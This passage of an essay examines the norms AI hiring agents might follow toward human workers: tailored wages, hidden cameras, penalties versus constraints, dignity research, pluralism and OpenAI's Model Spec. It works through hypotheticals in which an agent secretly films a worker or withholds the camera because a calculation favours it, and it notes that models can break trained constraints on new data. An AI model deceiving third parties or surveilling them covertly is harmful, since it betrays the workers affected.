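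The example exaggerates, because no agent can know exactly the least each worker would accept, and rival hirers would bid some pay up. But it shows that consent doesn't guarantee workers a good share of the gain, and that they ordinarily benefit a lot from competition among hirers and from hirers not knowing how little they would accept.

Ferguson's defense of low prices is also less convincing when an AI agent offers $50 because it estimates that this is the least the worker will accept. A human hirer may not know whether a worker who accepts $50 is doing a favor or would have liked more, but the agent has good evidence that the worker would have liked more.

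Even a defender of market prices can object to tailored offers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke argues in *Venditio* (1661) that a merchant may sell corn for more in a town close to famine than in a town with plenty, because scarcity has raised the price for everybody there. But if anchors normally cost £100, the merchant may not charge £5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. Locke thinks the just price depends on general supply and demand, not on one buyer's troubles.

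The same reasoning applies to wages. An agent may offer every carpenter $50 because the town has many carpenters who need work, but it may not offer one carpenter $50 because their rent is due and offer the next $120. Locke's principle therefore supports the rule drawn earlier from Leo XIII, that an agent must not lower its offer when it learns that a worker needs the money.

Companies already tailor pay to some extent. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the law professor Veena Dubal describes ride-hailing drivers whose pay for similar work varies according to formulas they can't see. Language models could extend this practice to jobs where pay used to be discussed in conversation. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues asked language models what salary a job applicant should request, and the advice varied markedly with the applicant's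 personal characteristics, including sex. The models were advising applicants, not setting wages, but an agent with the same bias could offer women less without being told to.

Workers could send their own agents to bargain, which would help but might also make pay depend on who has the better software. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models bargained with one another over consumer goods, and different models got very different results for the people they represented. If that carries over to labor, the shelving worker's free assistant might do badly against the model the shop owner pays for. Workers would also be unlikely to haggle if they reacted like the players in the Minecraft experiment, who didn't seem to mind much when they thought an AI had underrated them.

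A defender of consent could accept a rule that an agent must tell a worker, before the worker accepts a job, if it used information about that particular worker to set the pay. A New York law that took effect in 2025 already requires a similar disclosure for many consumer prices. The worker would learn nothing from the notice about the owner's limit of $200, but would have a reason to ask what other people were getting for the same shelves.

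## The view that an agent should satisfy preferences

On the market-consent view, an agent may propose any terms that a worker would knowingly accept, but it still has to choose among them. The preference-satisfaction view gives it the goal of bringing about what people prefer. Developers already train AI models in a similar way, by collecting people's judgments of which answers are better and training the models to produce more like them. The view is also attractive because it seems to need no theory of dignity. An agent could count the worker's dislike of cameras, alongside the owner's wish to save money, simply because the worker has it.

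### Three targets and one camera

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguishes the preferences people reveal through their behavior from informed preferences, which they would have if they were rational and knew the facts. Revealed preferences are convenient for software because an agent can observe what people do and react at once. But behavior is reliable evidence only about choices people have faced. A worker who accepts $120 for the shelves reveals that they prefer the money to a free evening, but nothing about how they feel about the camera if nobody has mentioned it.

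The agent also needs to know whose preferences count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the question of whether developers should consider only the user or other people too. For the shelving job, the main candidates are the owner's preferences, both people's actual preferences, and both people's informed preferences. The table also includes felt experience, which people often confuse with preferences.

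| What the agent counts | Owner's saving | Worker's loss | Result of secret filming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's preferences | $15 | Not counted | +$15 |
| Both people's actual preferences | $15 | $10 | +$5 |
| Both people's informed preferences | $15 | $10 | +$5 |
| Both people's felt experience | $15 | $0 | +$15 |

Every total is positive, so the agent films in all four cases.

An agent that serves only the owner might still leave the camera off if the owner is decent. Many shopkeepers would be ashamed to learn that they had secretly filmed a carpenter to save $15, and an agent that knew this would take that shame into account. But this owner only said "cheaply", and a worker's protection shouldn't depend on how well an agent guesses what a stranger would be ashamed of.

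An agent that counts both people's actual preferences has to include the worker's $10, even if the worker never finds out, because a preference can go unsatisfied without the person knowing. For example, someone who wants their letters kept private doesn't get what they want if a neighbor steams them open and reseals them perfectly. But the owner's $15 still outweighs the worker's $10.

Informed preferences give the same total here because the worker already understands what a camera does. They could change the total if the owner planned to sell the footage to a company that trains robots. A worker who knew that might want $30. The total would then fall to –$15, and the agent would leave the camera off. Information can raise or lower the worker's figure, but the agent still weighs that figure against the saving.

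If only felt experience counts, a worker who never learns of the camera loses nothing, so Bengt did nothing wrong by secretly watching the man at the gym, who had no complaints. But someone can be happy with a well-paid job overall and still dislike part of it, and the man's good mood doesn't show what he would have said if Bengt had asked him about the camera beforehand.

An agent that cares only about the sum of both people's gains has, oddly, no reason to prefer an honest offer, because disclosing the camera doesn't change that sum. If the agent thinks there is even a 1% chance that a worker will be offended by the camera and walk away, it will prefer to keep the camera secret.

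The total doesn't determine the pay either. Each extra dollar for the worker is a dollar less for the owner, so $50 and $120 are equally good. Most people who want to add up preferences would object that a dollar matters more to someone who is short of money. Suppose it matters twice as much to the worker as to the owner. Then the camera does $20 worth of harm and saves only $15, so the agent leaves it off. But every dollar that moves from the owner to the worker also raises the total. The agent therefore pays $200, the most it can offer without making the owner worse off than with no shelves, and few owners would use it again.

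The defender of preferences can give a better reply about the camera by judging the policy rather than the single job. Suppose agents secretly film 1,000 workers, for a net gain of $5,000. The filming becomes known, and the next 1,000 workers worry about hidden cameras on every job. If each would pay $6 to be rid of the worry, the policy has done more harm than good. This is a reason against secret filming, particularly for software that makes the same decision thousands of times, but it depends on the filming becoming known. An agent confident of keeping the secret would have no such reason, yet a worker who can never find out seems to have at least as strong a complaint as one who does.

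### A penalty and a constraint

A developer could also tell the agent directly that secret filming is bad. Let *V* be whatever the agent is trying to increase, and let *c* be 1 if it films secretly and 0 if it doesn't. The developer can then write the instruction in either of these forms:

- **Penalty:** maximize *V* − *λc*, where *λ* is the price of filming secretly.
- **Constraint:** maximize *V* subject to *c* = 0.

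Suppose *V* is the owner's saving, $15 on this job, and the penalty *λ* is $12. Filming gives 15 − 12 = 3 and not filming gives 0, so the agent films. A $20 penalty would stop it on this job, but not on a larger one where the camera saves $25. The constraint would rule out filming however much the camera saved.

If *V* already includes the worker's $10 loss, the $12 penalty is enough to deter filming on this job, since 5 − 12 is negative. On the larger job, though, the agent would still gain 25 − 10 − 12 = 3 by filming, so counting the worker's loss reduces the gain from filming but doesn't rule it out.

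A million-dollar penalty would stop an agent from secretly filming anyone who puts up shelves, but many rules set a limit instead of a ban, and an hourly penalty can't reliably enforce a limit. Suppose the shelves take four hours, the camera saves $3.75 an hour, and the specification lets the agent film for one hour. The agent films all four hours if the penalty is $3 an hour and none if it is $4. At exactly $3.75, the agent does equally well however long it films, so it has no reason to stop after one hour.

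The same difficulty arises in training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers of neural networks too often turn firm requirements into penalties. They prove that sometimes no penalty gives the right answer. Their example is to minimize cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* no higher than a limit *ε* between 0 and 1. The answer is *x* = arcsin *ε*. If one replaces the limit with a penalty and minimizes cos *x* + *λ* sin *x*, every *λ* below 1 gives *x* = π/2, which breaks the limit. Every *λ* above 1 gives *x* = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos *x* as large as it can be. At *λ* = 1 the two wrong answers tie.

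Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take repeated training runs. In one of the paper's examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and the search took seven runs. The paper also illustrates an alternative in which the developer specifies the limit and the software adjusts the penalty during training, raising it while the network breaks the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare.

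Ramirez and colleagues' most important point for hired workers is that rules make a company more accountable than penalties do. A company that lowers *λ* from 20 to 12 can call this routine tuning, and nobody outside would know that its agents had started filming people, but a company that changes "never film secretly" to "film secretly when it saves more than $12" has to write that down. They accept that penalties are right for matters of degree. In the shelving case, these might include the number of messages the agent sends the worker, since a few extra questions are a nuisance but sometimes worth it.

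They also admit that a model can meet a constraint in training and violate it on new data, so writing *c* = 0 into the training objective doesn't guarantee an honest agent. In the camera example, the harness could add a second safeguard and block access to the video until the agent has notified the worker.

Someone who thinks an agent should satisfy preferences can still object that constraints lead to absurd results when the stakes are high. If secretly filming one worker would prevent a murder, surely the agent should film. But such cases hardly arise for most constraints on hirers, because the agent can comply by giving the worker information. A rule that forced the agent to choose between a small wrong and a disaster would need an exception, but a requirement to disclose cameras rarely forces that choice.

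Another answer is that preferences can include constraints. A worker might prefer never to be filmed secretly, however much money it would save, and an agent could take that preference into account. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the technical version of this point, that a reward function, the score a system learns to maximize, is flexible enough to encode any behavior a developer wants, including respect for rights. That is true, but a developer who gives secret filming an infinitely bad score has adopted the constraint and still needs a reason for it. The result of the calculation can't be that reason, because the developer chose the score that produced it.

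### What workers would give up for respect

Dignity at work matters to low-paid workers as well as professors, judging by the pay workers say they would give up for it. In *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, Dube, Naidu and Reich (2022) used Facebook advertisements aimed at Walmart workers to collect 10,211 surveys. They described 22,137 hypothetical jobs and asked people whether they would leave their current job for them. They randomly varied the pay around each person's current wage, along with the jobs' other features, so the answers show how much pay each feature was worth to workers.

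Four of the features made up what the researchers called dignity: being able to express yourself at work, coworkers who help, a supervisor who treats you with respect, and a supervisor who treats everyone fairly. An improvement of one standard deviation, a typical difference between the Walmart jobs in the sample, was worth 6% to 8% of wages to workers. Going from the lowest rating on all four to the highest was worth as much as a 20% raise, or about $2.70 an hour at the sample's average wage of $13.54.

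The job offers were hypothetical, and people may overstate how much they care about respect when no real pay is at stake. Dube and colleagues gave a link to real job advertisements to people who said they would leave their jobs, and more of them clicked it when the hypothetical wage was higher. This supports the answers about pay better than the answers about dignity. Women also made up 73% of the sample, compared with 54% of Walmart's workforce.

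None of the study's four questions was about monitoring, so it doesn't provide a price for the camera. Walmart workers may not mind cameras much. The American Prospect reports that in interviews with Adam Reich and Peter Bearman, they complained much more often about arbitrary supervisors than about low pay, and surveillance in the stores was a minor concern. That fits Anderson's worry about unchecked power better than the worry about secret filming, but people who know about the cameras in a store are in a different position from someone who doesn't know they are being filmed.

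Work can also matter to people apart from what it pays. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh to a control group, a group that received cash, or a group that was offered work. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study, also titled *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, the control group got 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering surveys, and the cash group got 450 taka a week. The workers got 150 taka a day for about three days a week, so they earned about as much as the cash group received. Four times a day, they recorded what their neighbors were doing, and the researchers told them that this would help aid groups improve their services.

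After about two months, the workers scored 0.21 units higher than the control group on an index that combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth. Hussam and colleagues reported in a 2021 working paper that the cash alone did not improve wellbeing and that the benefits of work were concentrated among men. Sixty-six percent of the workers were willing to keep working without pay for a while.

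This is stronger evidence that work has a value of its own than the studies of unemployment, because it compares work with cash, while people who become unemployed lose an income along with a job. But it doesn't show that every kind of work has this value. The refugees' job got them out among other people, and they knew its purpose. A person who cuts boards to a list of lengths, for an agent that never says they are for shelves, may get much less out of the work.

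Defenders of the preference view can fairly cite both studies as support. The Walmart workers prefer respect and the refugees prefer to be busy, so an agent that counts their preferences will take both into account. It would never treat a worker with contempt, because doing so saves nothing. It might even treat workers better than the market does. In Dube and colleagues' model, an employer with little competition designs the job to keep the worker who is closest to leaving, and that worker cares less than the others about how the company treats them. An agent that counted everybody's preferences would also consider what the other workers want.

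A price for dignity still doesn't settle whether a hirer may buy it, let alone take it. If a thief offers to sell you your own bicycle and you would pay up to $80 to get it back, that shows how much the bicycle matters to you, but it doesn't entitle the thief to $80. Similarly, a worker might accept a cut of $2.70 an hour to get away from a contemptuous supervisor, but that doesn't mean an employer may charge $2.70 an hour for ordinary politeness. Somebody has to decide what the worker is entitled to before bargaining starts, and has to do so on grounds other than willingness to pay.

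The price workers put on good treatment is also partly a result of poverty. Dube and colleagues found that wages and good treatment are complements, meaning that the more a job pays, the more money good treatment is worth to the worker. So an agent that relied on these prices would conclude that the worst-paid workers need the least respect. Raising pay didn't seem to reduce respect, though. When Walmart introduced a company-wide minimum wage of $11 an hour, dignity did not detectably decline in the states where the minimum raised pay most.

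### Preferences that adjust to bad options

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to a lack of better options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated the idea with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's new preference is sincere, but leaving him without grapes because he no longer wants any would serve him poorly.

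The shelving worker who accepts $50 still wants $120 and takes $50 because nobody has offered more, so they aren't like the fox. A worker with an adaptive preference would think their work was worth only $50, or would have stopped minding cameras because every job has one. An agent that counts preferences handles the worker who still wants $120 reasonably well, since it can see the unmet wish, but it handles the resigned worker badly. If the resigned worker's dislike of being filmed falls from $10 to $2, the agent will film for any saving above $2.

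Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades and accepted that the better-paid work went to men. Nussbaum concludes that satisfying preferences is not enough, and proposes a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, whether or not they have learned to want them. A critic can object that this puts a philosopher's wishes in place of Jayamma's. The objection would be even stronger against an AI agent that set aside a carpenter's wishes, because the agent knows far less about the carpenter than Nussbaum knew about Jayamma.

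Serene Khader answers part of this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Khader warns against treating people in bad circumstances as though they can't think for themselves, because many of them are bargaining shrewdly with what they have. Outsiders who suspect that a preference is adaptive should talk to the person, help to improve their options, and see whether the preference persists.

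The refugees show why this caution is right. Formal employment is illegal for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, according to a review of the work of Hussam and colleagues, so their willingness to work for nothing could look like a case of people learning to want the little they can get. Yet work did make them feel better, and it would be wrong to tell them that they only thought they wanted it. Their preference is a good reason to offer them work, but not to withhold pay. Harvard Kennedy School draws a similar conclusion in its summary of the study and calls for legal protections such as wage floors. An agent told to hire cheaply in such a camp would find that two-thirds of the workers would do the job for free, at least for a time.

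Appealing to informed preferences, or what people would want if they knew more, may not solve the problem, because Jayamma may already have known exactly what the men earned. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that when preferences adapt to an oppressive environment, the new ones are no better informed than the old, so an appeal to information doesn't show which ones an AI system should follow. Asking what Jayamma would want if she had grown up with better options requires a view about which options are better, and therefore about how people should live or what others owe them.

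An agent that hires people can also change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want. Suppose a carpenter would want $10 to accept a camera on the first job, but would settle for $2 after twenty filmed jobs. The agent would record an improvement of $8 per job, although the carpenter has only given up.

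A rule that forbids an agent to change what workers want would be too broad, since even a friendly message about a new kind of drill might break it. A rule that the agent must disclose the camera avoids this problem. It applies equally to a carpenter who minds the camera and one who stopped minding years ago, so the agent gains nothing by wearing down workers' objections. The rule against lowering an offer to a worker who needs the money could similarly protect a worker who has learned to expect little.

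### The norms of a hirer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms suited to their social role instead of with preferences. Everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those norms. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from values and reasons, often on the spot. People's values may also not reduce to a single score. A score works well enough for buying groceries, where most shoppers can say how much extra they would pay for better tomatoes, but not for an assistant that helps with someone's whole life over many years.

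They think developers partly do this already. People who rate a model's answers for training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they themselves would like. This is closer to judging whether a knife is a good knife.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues most often discuss the role of an assistant to one person. An AI agent that hires must also deal with a worker, whose interests partly conflict with its principal's. An estate agent works for the seller and may push for a high price without giving the buyer grounds for complaint. But in many places the estate agent may not hide a leaking roof. By analogy, an AI agent that hires would bargain for its principal, tell the worker the truth about the job, judge the shelves by the standard it announced, and see that the worker gets the agreed pay.

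This approach handles loyalty better than adding up preferences does. Under that method, an agent betrayed the worker with a secret camera when it counted only the owner's preferences, and betrayed the owner by paying $200 when it counted the worker's dollars double. People who take on roles usually owe different things to each side. Andon Labs in effect asked for such a role when it called for a constitution for AI employers.

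The role gives less guidance on pay, because bargaining is part of a hirer's job. Some people would say that a good hirer never pays a skilled carpenter less than half the going rate, while others would admire a hirer who managed it. Basing the norms on what hirers now do is also a problem, because a role can be well understood and still unjust, as a plantation overseer's was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by requiring everyone affected to negotiate the norms, but the result then depends mostly on who takes part. If companies that sell agents write the norms for hirers without asking any workers, "the normal practice of the role" may soon include monitoring workers with cameras.

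A defender of preferences could say that such an agreement is just another way to satisfy preferences, since people will agree to the norms they prefer. This is partly right, but a judgment about a norm differs from a wish about a particular evening. The shop owner may think that hirers shouldn't secretly film people and still want to do it this Friday to save $15. An agent that follows the norm the owner accepts will not film, even though adding up the wishes would lead it to do so.

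### People who would rather have the money

The strongest objection is to the claim that work should be meaningful. In *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism* (1987), Richard Arneson argued that governments should not guarantee everyone meaningful work, by which he meant interesting work that calls for intelligence and initiative, with freedom to decide how to do it and a democratic say in the business. People can reasonably want other things from a job, such as high pay, short hours or pleasant company. A right to meaningful work, he argued, would favor people who care about job satisfaction over "equally wise fans of those other goods" (quoted in Yeoman, *Conceptualising Meaningful Work as a Fundamental Human Need*, 2014).

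A parent can earn $120 by putting up shelves, either in two hours by following an agent's detailed instructions or in four hours by planning the job alone. The parent wants to be home by bedtime and chooses the instructions. If a rule made the agent offer only the longer, more interesting version, the parent would have to work two more hours because someone else thinks that is a better way to spend the evening.

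Arneson's argument was about what a state may do. A shopkeeper who likes to offer interesting jobs imposes nothing on anybody, but a company that writes one specification for millions of agents has a reach closer to a government's, so Arneson's objection applies to it almost as strongly as it does to a state.

The objection defeats several of the rules that dignity seemed to support. Schwartz's conclusion about routine jobs and Bowie's obligation to provide meaningful work both fail if the worker would rather have the money. The ban on splitting a job unless splitting saves more than 10% is also hard to defend, because the $12 saved on a $120 job could go to people who would rather have it than more varied work that evening. The rule that the agent should leave the method to the worker still holds, but only because it lets workers ask for instructions.

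This objection doesn't apply to most of the other rules. A worker who cares only about money needs to know the wage, who owes it and when it will arrive at least as much as a worker who loves carpentry. The same is true of knowing about the camera. These rules resemble what John Rawls called primary goods, which Hsieh (2008), in *Survey Article*, describes as conditions and all-purpose means that people need whatever they want from life. A rule against insults also favors no particular way of life. Even a floor on pay avoids this objection, since money is useful for almost anything, though there are other objections to it under the market-consent view.

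Hearing appeals costs money, and a worker who trusts the agent might prefer an extra $3 to the right to appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists whether workers may trade protections for higher pay as an open moral question. Workers can't sensibly give up disclosure, because without it they don't know what they are selling, but they could sensibly give up appeals if they knew how often the agent rejects good work. An agent could quickly come to offer only jobs without an appeal, though, so a specification that allows this trade should also require the agent to offer the same job with an appeal, at a stated price.

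Arneson later changed his mind, and *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited* (Arneson 2009) argues that fairness to people who are badly off might require providing meaningful work after all. Some people have come to need such work through no fault of their own, and Arneson thinks that providing it may be the most sensible way to compensate them. Russell Keat's *Reply to Arneson* (2009) defends part of the original paper against Arneson's later view. Arneson's revised argument supports giving interesting work to someone who is miserable without it, but it gives no reason to press such work on the parent who wants to get home.

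Others reject the idea that meaningful work is only a preference. Yeoman calls it a fundamental need, because a dull job can wear down the abilities that people use in the rest of their lives, so hobbies and family can't easily make up for it. Her argument draws on Schwartz and on the same research by Kohn and Schooler. It also relates to adaptive preferences, since someone who has spent years drilling holes at marked points may sincerely say that they like not having to think. Althorpe, in *Meaningful work, nonperfectionism, and reciprocity*, ties meaningful work to reciprocity, the idea that people who cooperate owe each other something in return, to avoid relying on a view of the good life.

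Hsieh suggests a compromise that an agent could follow more easily than most employers could. An economy that offers only routine jobs isn't neutral either, because it favors people who don't mind them. So a neutral state might have to guarantee a reasonable option of meaningful work without making anyone take it. Similarly, an agent that splits a job into parts could be required to post the whole job too, with the same total pay and deadline. In the shelving case, it would post one job at $50 next to the four at $12.50. An auditor could compare the postings, and the carpenter who likes variety could see that there are shelves to build.

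The rule costs the owner little, because posting is nearly free and the total pay is the same. It won't help if the owner needs the whole job done by Friday and one person would take until Saturday, and it does nothing about the $50.

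## How a pluralist specification could include dignity constraints

When an agent posts the shelving job both whole and as four separate parts, a worker who likes variety and a worker who likes simple tasks can both get what they want. A pluralist specification is meant to do the same for people who disagree about morality, through rules that they can all accept or can adjust for themselves. Political philosophers have long worked on a similar problem for states, and AI researchers now borrow their methods.

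### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about how to live, however freely they argued. Even someone who had found the true morality couldn't expect to persuade everyone. As *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* points out, a developer who built one moral doctrine into a powerful AI system would be imposing it on people who reject it. Rawls's alternative was an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles on a limited subject for their own religious or philosophical reasons. Prompt payment of workers is a good candidate. A Jewish owner can accept it because of Leviticus, a Muslim owner because of the hadith about paying workers before their sweat dries, and a free-market atheist because people should keep their promises.

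Iason Gabriel, who wrote that paper, considers human rights a possible worldwide consensus of this kind. Some people accept them because they hold life sacred, others because they see them as a contract between citizen and state, and others because they seem to promote welfare. But human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so a developer would still have to work out what they require of an agent that hires a carpenter. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found them converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. These principles are so general that it would be hard to derive a price for the shelves from "fairness".

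The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noticed that people often agree more easily about particular cases than about principles. In a 1995 article, he called such agreements "incompletely theorized." For example, a Kantian and a defender of the free market can agree that the agent should disclose the camera without settling whose reason is right. The Kantian thinks nobody can consent to being deceived, while the defender of the free market thinks hidden facts distort the price.

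OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports a similar experience with the Model Spec, the company's specification for its models. The people who write it often reach real consensus once they state a trade-off precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. People at one company probably have more in common than a libertarian and a pope do, so this is only mildly encouraging.

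Such agreements can break down in new cases. Suppose the shop already has a camera to deter burglars, and the agent can open its feed but doesn't plan to. People who agreed on "disclose monitoring" for different reasons may disagree about whether the rule covers this camera. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, borrows an approach from law, in which a democratic authority issues a general rule and decisions in particular cases gradually give it content. People can then agree on what a rule means in practice while still disagreeing about values. Caputo suggests using AI to create cases for this purpose. A specification could include the burglar camera as an example, with a ruling that the agent must disclose any camera it can watch.

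### Three kinds of pluralism

AI researchers also use "pluralism" for ways of making a model's answers reflect a range of views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.)
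- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a perspective that someone has chosen, such as a philosophy or a culture.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a particular population does. If 70% of a town would answer "yes", the model answers "yes" 70% of the time.

These definitions work better for conversation than for hiring, because an agent that hires has to act, which here means posting the job at one price. Before posting it, the agent could give the owner an Overton-pluralistic answer about pay: $50 would probably find somebody, $120 is customary, and many people would think that anything much lower takes advantage of the worker.

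Distributional pluralism would be a bad rule of conduct. If 30% of the town saw nothing wrong with secret filming, an agent following the rule would secretly film 30% of workers. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control. An agent could still use a model of the town's opinions to predict how people will react to a posting.

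Steering is the most useful of the three, since a Catholic owner could ask for Leo XIII's wage floor and a Jewish owner could ask that workers be paid by morning. But the choice belongs to the owner, who could just as easily pick a view on which workers are owed very little. Sorensen and colleagues want limits on customization, and admit that somebody has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt.

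A developer who says an agent can be steered toward a particular perspective also has to show that the steering works. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may change its answers to suit a specified perspective but still not represent it faithfully. An agent told to follow Jewish law on wages might quote Deuteronomy's rule of same-day payment in every message and still pay for Friday's work on Tuesday. Payment records would be better evidence of whether the agent follows the law than its messages.

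### Asking what people would agree to

Contractualists judge rules by whether people would agree to them under fair conditions. The entry for a 2025 paper by Gabriel and Keeling in PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". They argue that telling AI systems to be helpful, honest and harmless is incomplete guidance. The shelving agent would struggle with it, because paying $50 is most helpful to the owner and paying $200 is most helpful to the worker.

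Real negotiations among everyone affected would take too long for most decisions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate them. For ordinary cases, a system can follow a rule, which they treat as the stored result of an earlier bargain. For unusual cases with high stakes, it can simulate a negotiation among the people involved, or ask them. In one version of the proposal, the system picks the method *m* that maximizes the expected value of

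∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method produces, Δ*u*ᵢ is person *i*'s gain from it, ∏ multiplies these gains as in Nash's rule, and *C* measures the resources used in thinking and asking people questions.

Levine and colleagues tested part of this on four language models. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when nobody can reach the collaborator. In half of the cases, following the usual rule was the right answer. In the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models prompted to follow rules did well on the first half and badly on the second. Models prompted to simulate bargaining were nearly perfect on both but used the most text. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between on accuracy and amount of text. But Levine and colleagues also wrote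 the correct answers, based on what a good bargain would produce, so it isn't surprising that simulated bargaining scored best.

Simulation could go badly wrong in the shelving case. Nash's rule sets the price at $125 without a camera and $137.50 with one, and each side gains $2.50 more with the camera. So an agent that simulated the bargain would film the worker and pay $137.50. It might not mention the camera, because it had already calculated that the worker would agree. Levine and colleagues wouldn't approve, since they exclude agreements that involve deception. But the agent might not classify this as deception, because it calculated that the worker would benefit. Guessing makes sense when nobody can reach the collaborator. The agent can message the shelving worker, so it should ask.

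Like Nash's rule, this proposal gives less to a worker who has no good alternatives. Not all contractualists accept that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor standards that developers can justify to each person affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest rebuilding Levine and colleagues' approach around impartial deliberation. The worker has good reason to reject a rule that pays people less because they are poor, and the owner has good reason to reject one that always sets the price at $200, which still leaves many prices in between. Where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would fall back on minimal safety standards.

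*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing a company's AI agents through literal contracts, so that nobody has to depend on an agent's benevolence. Pettit would welcome that, since he thinks people who depend on a master's kindness are unfree. But the owner's side usually writes a hired worker's contract, and the worker can only accept or refuse it, so some rules have to be in place before anyone offers one.

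### Seven rules and who supports them

| Rule | Who supports it, and why | Who doesn't require it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the AI and any monitoring | Kantians: nobody can consent to deception. Market-consent view: these facts can affect the price. Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist teaching: bans on deception, spying or trickery | The older Catholic encyclicals have no specific rule. An agent that adds up preferences may prefer secrecy |
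| State the purpose truthfully | Kantians and the market-consent view: a false purpose hides what the worker is agreeing to. Schwartz: people should understand the ends they work for. Right livelihood: workers should be able to avoid harmful jobs | An agent that adds up preferences, when a lie would raise the total |
| Pay promptly | Jewish, Catholic and Islamic teaching: workers depend on their wages. Republicans: unpaid wages give the hirer power | The market-consent view requires only the agreed date. The Buddhist discourses set no deadline |
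| Pay at least a floor | Catholic teaching: need should not set the wage. Jewish law, in part: a price far below the market can be unfair. Honneth: people should be able to live on their pay | The market-consent view and most Islamic jurists. Kantians have only a general duty to help |
| Let the worker stop, and pay for work done | Jewish law: nobody is another person's servant. Republicans: the freedom to leave limits the hirer's power | Leo XIII and most Islamic jurists hold workers to fair agreements. The market-consent view enforces whatever the two sides agreed |
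| Give access to a human before dismissal or non-payment | Leo XIV: people should be able to contest decisions. Republicans: somebody must check the hirer's power | The market-consent view requires only a warning |
| Avoid needlessly fragmented work | Schwartz: routine work leaves no room for autonomy. Marx: workers should control what they do. Schumacher: work should develop people's abilities | The market-consent view. Arneson's early work: some people reasonably prefer other things |

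If people of every view could veto a rule, none of these rules would survive. But someone who doesn't require a rule may have no objection to it. A Buddhist who knows of no deadline for wages has no reason to object when the agent pays by morning. Opponents of a wage floor do have a reason, because they think some people would lose their jobs. Arneson's parent, who wants to be home by bedtime, has a reason to object to a rule against simple tasks.

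A dignity rule can be a fixed minimum if people who don't require it could easily live with it. If the rule would stop some workers and hirers from making a deal that both have good reasons to want, it should be a default that a principal may change openly. Rules that reflect taste or faith can be off until someone asks for them.

A principal who wants to film secretly would also lose something under a fixed rule on disclosure, but the rule prevents a deal that the worker hasn't knowingly made. It is harder to decide whether the right to stop should be fixed, because Catholics and Muslims may sincerely believe that a worker should finish the job.

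### What the Model Spec already covers

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), instructions have five levels of authority. When two conflict, the higher one wins.

| Level | Who can change it | A rule that matters for hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | Don't facilitate illegal acts; protect people's privacy |
| System | OpenAI | Comply with applicable laws |
| Developer | The company that builds a product on the model | A marketplace's own instructions to its hiring agent |
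| User | The user or developer, by an explicit instruction | Don't lie to third parties; don't engage in gratuitous abuse |
| Guideline | The user or developer, even by implication | Style, such as not swearing |

OpenAI also lists red lines that apply wherever people use its models. One forbids using them to facilitate severe harms, such as forced labor, so OpenAI already treats one rule about work as non-negotiable. That rule probably wouldn't help the shelving worker. Leo XIII called people who accept bad terms out of need victims of force, but OpenAI lists forced labor alongside torture and human trafficking, which suggests a much narrower meaning.

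This is the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. These updates mostly concern teenagers, but they also cover false premises and being clear about what a model can do. The notes mention no change to the levels of authority or the red lines.

The rule against lying already protects workers considerably. It covers third parties as well as users, and it includes misleading people by omission. An owner who only says "cheaply" hasn't overridden it, so the agent should mention the camera. But the owner could override the default by typing "don't tell the worker about the camera", unless a law or another rule applied. (OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead others may violate its usage policies.) OpenAI says it requires explicit instructions for such changes because they keep the change "transparent and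 legible", but the change is transparent only to the owner, since the worker never sees the instruction.

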